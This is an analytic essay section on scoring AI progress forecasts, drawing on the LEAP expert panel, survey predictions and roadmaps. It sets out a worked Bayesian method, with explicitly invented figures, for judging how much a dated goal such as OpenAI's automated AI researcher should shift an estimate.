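### LEAP and the scores of 2026

In 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) to ask roughly the same people new questions every month for three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) covers the first answers from 339 experts. They include computer scientists, economists, people in industry and staff of policy institutes, so the panel is broader than the AI Impacts samples.

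LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports the second round, which ran from 18 August to 15 September 2025 and asked for the chance that AI would "solve or substantially assist" in solving a Millennium problem. The experts gave a 60% chance by 2040. The Riemann proof easily meets this wording, which allows for a human partner. If the experts had thought the event equally likely in every year, 60% over about 15 years would mean about 6% a year, or 7% by November 2026. They probably expected AI to improve and so would have given the first year even less. The experts were right that it would probably happen, but they expected it to take much longer.

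Todd, a member of the panel, published the most detailed scoring so far in October 2026:

| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics problems) | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming contests) | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time (METR) | most of the panel: 3 hours by end of 2026 | reached in April 2026 |
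| Work tasks done with AI help | most of the panel: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd underestimated the scores on both tests, though by less than most of the panel did. Todd attributes this partly to a mistake about scale. If a score doubles from 2% to 4%, a steady trend would next take it to 8%, not 6%, so forecasters who add the same number of points each year will be too low until the score approaches 100%. Todd had also expected the faster progress since 2024 to slow partway back to the older rate, but it continued.

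This scorecard has weaknesses. Todd had argued in early 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, and he has an interest in showing that sceptics were wrong. The tests also measure what computers can check, and progress was unusually fast during the 18 months covered. But the forecasts for revenue and use at work, which do not depend on tests, were also too low.

Heads of AI companies were the main group that erred towards optimism. Todd suggests that a reader who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months, a relative slip of 0 to 2, would have done well. This is one commentator's rule of thumb, and the laboratories' dated goals include both better and worse cases.

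The institute that runs LEAP first reported that experts saw a 23% chance of "rapid progress" by 2030. It had actually asked them what share of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of events. An expert who is sure that 23% will choose it gives the same answer as one who sees a 23% chance that everybody will. But the first expert thinks a panel majority for "rapid" is impossible. The institute corrected the description after readers pointed this out, according to the discussion under its announcement *Introducing LEAP*.

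In June 2026 the panel revisited one of its first questions, about AI's effect on society by 2040, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Repeating questions makes it possible to measure how forecasts change among largely the same people, which AI Impacts cannot do because it draws a new sample each time. Some newer questions will be harder to score because they depend on AI progress being rapid. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports forecasts of what such progress could bring, including a ten-year rise in life expectancy, which cannot be scored if progress is slow.

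### Where forecasters were too early

The 2016 survey can be checked because some of its forecast dates have arrived or are close. Researchers gave AI an even chance of writing good high-school essays by 2026 and of driving a truck better and more cheaply than a person by 2027. Language models could write the essays by about 2023, three years early on a ten-year forecast, which is a relative slip of about −0.3. Aurora's driverless trucks ran on a few American motorway routes in 2025, but a machine that can replace truck drivers in general looks very unlikely by 2027. Later respondents evidently agreed, since they moved the date back.

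Forecasts about work as a whole were probably also too early. For *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 what share of all paid human tasks machines could feasibly do. The median answers were 21.5% in 2018, 40% in 2023 and 60% in 2028. Nobody has measured this share directly. The nearest evidence is the Remote Labor Index, on which AI agents still fail at most freelance projects. Because each project contains many tasks, this result understates the share of tasks they can do. Even so, machines in 2023 could do very little physical work and only some office work, so the 40% forecast is hard to defend.

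Individual predictions about jobs have a worse record. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks four of five settled predictions as missed. One of the misses is the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's advice in 2016 to stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within about five years. The one prediction that came true was the Olympiad gold medal. However, the site picks the "loudest" predictions, which are seldom cautious.

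According to Todd, most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on economic output or employment by 2026, and so far they have been right. They slightly underestimated how much people would use AI at work, so they were not too optimistic about everyday use either.

It is too soon to fully judge the forecasts about robotics. The 2023 respondents expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee within ten years, and to wire a house by 2040, and neither date has come. Truck driving is the only physical job with a forecast date close enough to judge, and the researchers' forecast was too early. In mathematics and programming, nearly every group in the surveys and panels gave forecasts that were too late. This difference resembles the one between software and climate technology in the tournament, but one job and two climate technologies are too few to establish a rule.

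## How far a roadmap date should move an estimate

AI researchers expected open problems in mathematics to last decades longer than they did, but they expected AI to drive trucks sooner than now looks likely, so no single correction suits every date. A reader has to work one out for each case, in five steps:

1. State what would count as arrival.
2. Decide whether the date is a trend, a requirement, a target or a forecast.
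3. Choose a reference class.
4. Turn the past slips in that class into a range of years.
5. Ask how much more likely the announcement is if its authors will meet the date than if they will miss it.

The worked example uses OpenAI's goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028. All the probabilities and past slips in the example are invented to show how the method works.

### From a date to a range of years

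The first step already matters here because OpenAI first described a fully autonomous researcher and now describes one under human supervision. Fortune (2026) describes the system as also able to set its own research questions. The example uses a strict version, in which a system at OpenAI chooses its questions and completes projects without human help by the end of March 2028. The looser version, with human supervision, warrants a higher starting probability.

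The second step is easier because the date is a target. Altman called it plausible, but people use that word for both a 20% chance and a 60% chance, so the reader has to estimate the probability.

For the third and fourth steps, *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes a method that the British government adopted for transport projects in 2004. Planners collect finished projects similar to the new one, in large enough numbers for statistical analysis, and look at how far each went over budget. Flyvbjerg calculated from 172 road projects that planners should add 15% to a road budget for an even chance of staying within it, and 32% for an 80% chance. For railways, the figures are 40% and 57%. The correction depends on the type of project and how much risk the planner accepts.

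The same method works for dates if relative slip (the delay divided by the original lead time) replaces cost overrun. As an invented example, suppose a reader finds ten past dates that outsiders proposed for comparable advances in software. Eight of the advances have arrived, with relative slips of −0.3, 0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.5. The other two still haven't arrived, and their slips are at least 2 and at least 3. OpenAI's lead time was 29 months, so a relative slip of 0.5 means a delay of 14.5 months.

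| Share of the invented class that had arrived | Relative slip | Equivalent date for OpenAI's goal |
|---|---|---|
| 2 in 10 | 0 | March 2028 |
| 5 in 10 | 0.5 | June 2029 |
| 8 in 10 | 1.5 | November 2031 |

The range runs from March 2028 to November 2031, with a 20% chance that the advance arrives later or never. Because 14 of the 29 months have passed, any advance with a relative slip below about −0.5 would have arrived by now, so those very early cases would no longer count.

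Two of the ten advances arrived by the dates outsiders had given, so the reader starts with a 20% chance that OpenAI will meet its goal. If the class instead consisted of goals that AI laboratories had announced, its success rate would already include the evidence an announcement provides, and the reader would count that evidence again in the fifth step.

### What the announcement adds

The fifth step is simplest in odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A probability of 20% is odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25. Bayes' rule then gives

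new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if OpenAI will meet the goal ÷ probability of the evidence if it will miss)

Suppose the probability that a laboratory will have an automated researcher by March 2028 is 20%, or odds of 0.25. A laboratory that will succeed would announce this goal with probability 0.9. One that will miss the date might still announce it with probability 0.6, because ambitious goals attract investors and staff. After an announcement, the odds rise to 0.25 × 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 0.375, which is a probability of 27%. The increase is only seven percentage points because many laboratories that will miss the date would also announce the goal.

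In September 2026 OpenAI reported that it had met its earlier goal, the research intern. Suppose it would report this with probability 0.8 if it is on course for 2028 and 0.5 if it isn't. The odds that it is on course then rise from 0.375 to 0.375 × 0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6, a probability of 37.5%. If OpenAI had instead admitted missing the earlier goal, the odds would have fallen to 0.375 × 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.15, a probability of 13%.

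Evidence against the goal changes the estimate in the same way. Kirgis and colleagues found that AI agents did all the engineering for two research projects but produced papers that the graders rejected. If such a result has a probability of 0.6 when OpenAI will meet its goal and 0.9 when it won't, the odds of meeting the goal fall from 0.6 to 0.4, which is a probability of 29%. That cancels most of the increase from the intern. The figures below leave these tests out to keep the comparison simple.

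### Which inputs matter most

Here each row changes one invented input and leaves the others as they were. The starting result is 37.5%.

| Input | Value used | Values tried | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 20% | 10% to 40% | 21% to 62% |
| Goal announced, if OpenAI will miss it | 0.6 | 0.9 to 0.3 | 29% to 55% |
| Goal announced, if OpenAI will meet it | 0.9 | 0.7 to 1.0 | 32% to 40% |
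| Intern reported, if OpenAI will miss the 2028 goal | 0.5 | 0.8 to 0.2 | 27% to 60% |
| Intern reported, if OpenAI will meet the 2028 goal | 0.8 | 0.65 to 0.95 | 33% to 42% |

The starting probability matters most, followed by the chance that OpenAI would have made the same statements even if it were going to fail. This ranking depends partly on the range assumed for each input, because every input multiplies or divides the odds. The range is narrow for laboratories that are going to succeed, because they will very probably say so, and wider for failing laboratories, because nobody knows how often they make the same claims.

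A reader should therefore spend more time on the reference class than on the wording of the announcement, and should ask how likely OpenAI was to announce its intern even if it was not on course. The estimate of 0.5 for that probability may be too low, because OpenAI wrote the definition, set no minimum success rate and did the measuring itself. If outside testers had chosen the tasks and published how often the system finished them unaided, 0.2 would be easier to defend, and the same news would have raised the estimate to 60%.

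### Several roadmaps that copy one another

Suppose five organisations publish the same date, and each publication alone would multiply the odds by 1.5. If the five worked independently, the odds rise from 0.25 to 0.25 × 1.5⁵ ≈ 1.9, a probability of 65%. If four of them copied the first, only the first counts as evidence, so the odds rise to just 0.25 × 1.5 ≈ 0.38, a probability of 27%.

The philosopher Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, proves the second result. After one expert has endorsed a date, a second expert's agreement multiplies the odds by

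(chance of agreeing if the date is right) ÷ (chance of agreeing if the date is wrong)

A follower who always agrees has a 100% chance of agreeing whether the date is right or wrong, so the ratio is 1 and the agreement doesn't change the estimate. The same is true of someone who agrees 40% of the time in both cases. But if the second expert checks the first one's work and agrees 90% of the time when the date is right and 80% when it is wrong, the ratio is 1.125, and the estimate rises from 27% to 30%.

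The two European driving roadmaps of 2015 were probably close to this last case. The ERTRAC task force built on earlier work, including that of EPoSS, but its own experts could have objected. News reports are nearer the extreme, because journalists would have reported OpenAI's dates whether or not the company was going to meet them. Ten articles about one livestream therefore provide no more evidence than the livestream itself.

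Coady (2023), in *When experts disagree*, objects that Goldman's principle isn't true in general and that the proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. One reason for caution is that copiers choose whom to copy, so if a task force can tell a good roadmap from a bad one, its choice of which to copy is evidence. A reader can allow for this by setting the ratio a little above 1.

There is also a formula for sources that overlap without copying outright. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a group of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, give the result for J experts whose errors all have the same correlation ρ with one another:

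J ÷ (1 + (J − 1) × ρ)

Five roadmaps with a correlation of 0.8 count as 5 ÷ 4.2, or about 1.2, independent roadmaps. At that correlation, no number of roadmaps could count as more than 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25. In the example, all five would raise the estimate from 20% to 29%.

Measured correlations between experts are often that high. Broomell and Budescu cite 0.60 for staff of *Time* magazine who forecast its advertising pages, and 0.82 to 0.96 for economic modelling. But these are correlations between the experts' opinions, and the formula uses the correlation between their errors. Good forecasters agree partly because they are right, so the published figures overstate how redundant experts are.

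AI forecasts have the same problem. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mostly by AI models, notes that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates. It treats this agreement as a stronger signal because the methods are independent, but also warns that forecasters and laboratories share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same errors. If they do, their agreement is weaker evidence that the earlier dates are right.

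### When the announcement also changes the outcome

So far, this section has treated the announcement only as evidence of when a capability will arrive. A goal with money behind it can also help bring the result about. This coordination effect needs a separate term in the calculation.

Let 37.5% be the chance that OpenAI would succeed if nobody outside had heard of the goal. Suppose the publicity brings in chips, money and staff, and that these rescue one in ten of the cases in which OpenAI would otherwise have failed. The probability becomes

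0.375 + 0.625 × 0.1 ≈ 0.44

The effect can also go the other way because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, optimistic forecasts may provoke regulation that changes the path of development. If the publicity also led to rules that stopped one in ten of the successes, the result would be 0.375 × 0.9 + 0.625 × 0.1 = 0.40, eliminating most of the gain.

This effect is easy to count twice. The figures of 0.9 and 0.6 must be based on whether OpenAI would have met the goal without the publicity. A reader who based them on the actual outcome, including the extra investment, has already counted the effect and should skip the last step.

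The size of the rescued share depends on what is holding the technology back. For chip feature size it may have been large, because suppliers needed to know when to have their machines ready. For level 3 cars it was probably close to zero, since a roadmap date did not make drivers want the feature. OpenAI's case is mixed, because its computing plans depend on suppliers investing early, but more chips may not make up for poor research judgement.

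### Reference classes against detailed models

The whole example depends on the starting probability, and forecasters disagree about how to choose it. Some use reference classes, an approach often called the outside view. Others prefer the inside view, which starts from a detailed model of the technology and its obstacles.

Flyvbjerg retells the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's favourite example of the difference. Kahneman was on a team writing a school curriculum in Israel, and its members estimated that they needed another 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how long similar teams had taken. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and the rest had needed seven to ten years, but hadn't used this history when estimating. The team carried on and took eight years, a relative slip of 2.2 even against its longest estimate.

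This is only an anecdote, told by one of the method's inventors, but experiments with students' deadlines support the same conclusion. Forecasting tournaments offer some further support. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* describes a randomised trial of a one-hour training module that included the outside view. The module improved the volunteers' accuracy somewhat, but it also taught probability and ways to avoid bias, so we can't tell from the trial how much the outside view contributed.

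*Model Combination and Adjustment* argues that detailed models work best when people understand what drives a technology and few past cases resemble it. Its example is clock speed, where someone who knew the physics could have predicted that it would stop rising around 2005, even though the trend still pointed upwards. However, chip makers had already escaped two earlier power limits, and engineers who predicted the end of optical lithography were wrong for decades. A detailed model can show that the current method will fail, but it is much worse at showing that nobody will find another.

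For hard cases with few precedents, the economist Robin Hanson still recommends the outside view, while the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky prefers a cautious use of the inside view. The two views are easier to combine than this dispute suggests. *Gears Level & Policy Level* argues that past errors are more useful for correcting a detailed forecast than for replacing one. Relative slip makes this kind of correction. It starts from a plan's date and lengthens the wait by as much as similar plans have needed.

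Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"* argues that people now use the term "outside view" for many things besides reference classes, and recommends giving it up. The complaint about usage is fair. For example, "Technologies are always late" sounds like an outside view, but it isn't based on a list of cases, and solar power would be a counterexample.

### Whether AI has a reference class

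Many people object that nothing in the past resembles AI closely enough. Any event belongs to many classes, and the forecast depends on which one the forecaster picks. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* discusses the arbitrariness it brings to predictions about single cases. Three real relative slips show how serious it can be for OpenAI's goal:

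| Past case | Relative slip | Equivalent date for OpenAI's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Solving an open problem in mathematics (2023 survey) | −0.89 | January 2026 |
| Chip feature size (median, 1992 roadmap) | −0.09 | January 2028 |
| Level 3 driving on US freeways (2014 panel) | 1.25 | March 2031 |

The first date has already passed, which rules out that comparison, but the other two dates are more than three years apart. Someone who wants a particular answer can choose the reference class that gives it. *Model Combination and Adjustment* borrows the phrase "reference class tennis" for debates in which both sides do this and then stop discussing the question.

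One reply is to use several reference classes. As *Multitudinous outside views* puts it, "hedgehogs know one reference class, but foxes consult many hedgehogs". If dates for narrow software milestones prove right 35% of the time and dates for automating a whole job 5% of the time, equal weights give the 20% used in the example. Giving three quarters of the weight to software raises the starting probability to 27.5%, and giving three quarters to whole jobs lowers it to 12.5%. After the two updates, these become 48% and 26%. The choice of class matters, but people who disagree about it can at least see how much their estimates differ as a result.

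Another reply is that some of the alternatives are no better supported. Sarma and colleagues note that nobody can check forecasters' records on human-level AI, because it hasn't arrived, and that models based on computing power depend on quantities, such as the brain's computing capacity, whose estimates span several orders of magnitude. Past predictions about AI can be studied as a class, but the results are discouraging. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 such predictions, in which experts' dates were "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and past failed predictions". This is a reason to give little weight to any single date, whoever proposes it.

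These replies don't fully answer one version of the objection. No past technology did a growing share of the research on its own successor, so AI might arrive faster than any reference class suggests. In the invented class, the median date of June 2029 is about 30 months away. If research now runs at twice its old speed, as METR estimated for Anthropic, those 30 months become 15 and the median moves to March 2028, which is OpenAI's target. But OpenAI's planners probably assumed faster research when they chose that date, so this adjustment may count the same speed-up twice. A reader who isn't sure could use a median halfway between the two dates and extend the early end of the range.

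### What earns a roadmap more weight

A good feature of a roadmap lowers the probability that authors would have published the same date if they were going to miss it. In the example, cutting that probability from 0.6 to 0.3 raises the final estimate from 37.5% to 55%.

| Feature | A case that had it | A case that lacked it |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers have several ways to reach the result | Feature size, which kept shrinking without EUV | EUV, which had no substitute for its light source |
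| The firms involved control what the milestone needs | Chip makers and their suppliers | Level 3 cars, which had to wait for international rules |
| Outsiders can check the definition of arrival | The 2001 ITRS, with its rule of 10,000 chips a month | OpenAI's research intern |
| The date holds from one edition to the next | Level 4 driving in cities, 2015 to 2022 | The 16-gigabit memory chip |
| The authors mark what they doubt | The red cells of the ITRS | The single years in the EPoSS roadmap |

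These clues all have exceptions. The date for 450-millimetre wafers moved earlier, but the plan later failed. The survey forecast for when AI would solve an open mathematics problem moved to a later date shortly before AI solved one.

A roadmap date also deserves more weight when its lead time is short or its method is quantitative. *Modeling Progress in AI* (2015) states that, in AI, predictions from models are generally more accurate than intuition. Quantitative forecasts can still be far off. The 2001 clock-speed table was numerical and based on a model, but its figure for 2010 was about three times too high.

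How far a roadmap date should move an estimate also depends on what its authors stand to gain. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports with nonprofit funding reached unfavourable conclusions but only 5% of those with drug-company funding did. Good news from an interested party is therefore much weaker evidence than bad news from the same party. The statement by BMW's head of development that level 3 driving wasn't profitable deserved more weight than any carmaker's launch date.

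A roadmap date is also more credible when the firms behind it have committed money they cannot get back, because a firm that doubts the date can sign a roadmap at no cost but will hesitate to build a factory. The chip makers' investment in ASML came before EUV succeeded, but it did not make 450-millimetre wafers worth producing.
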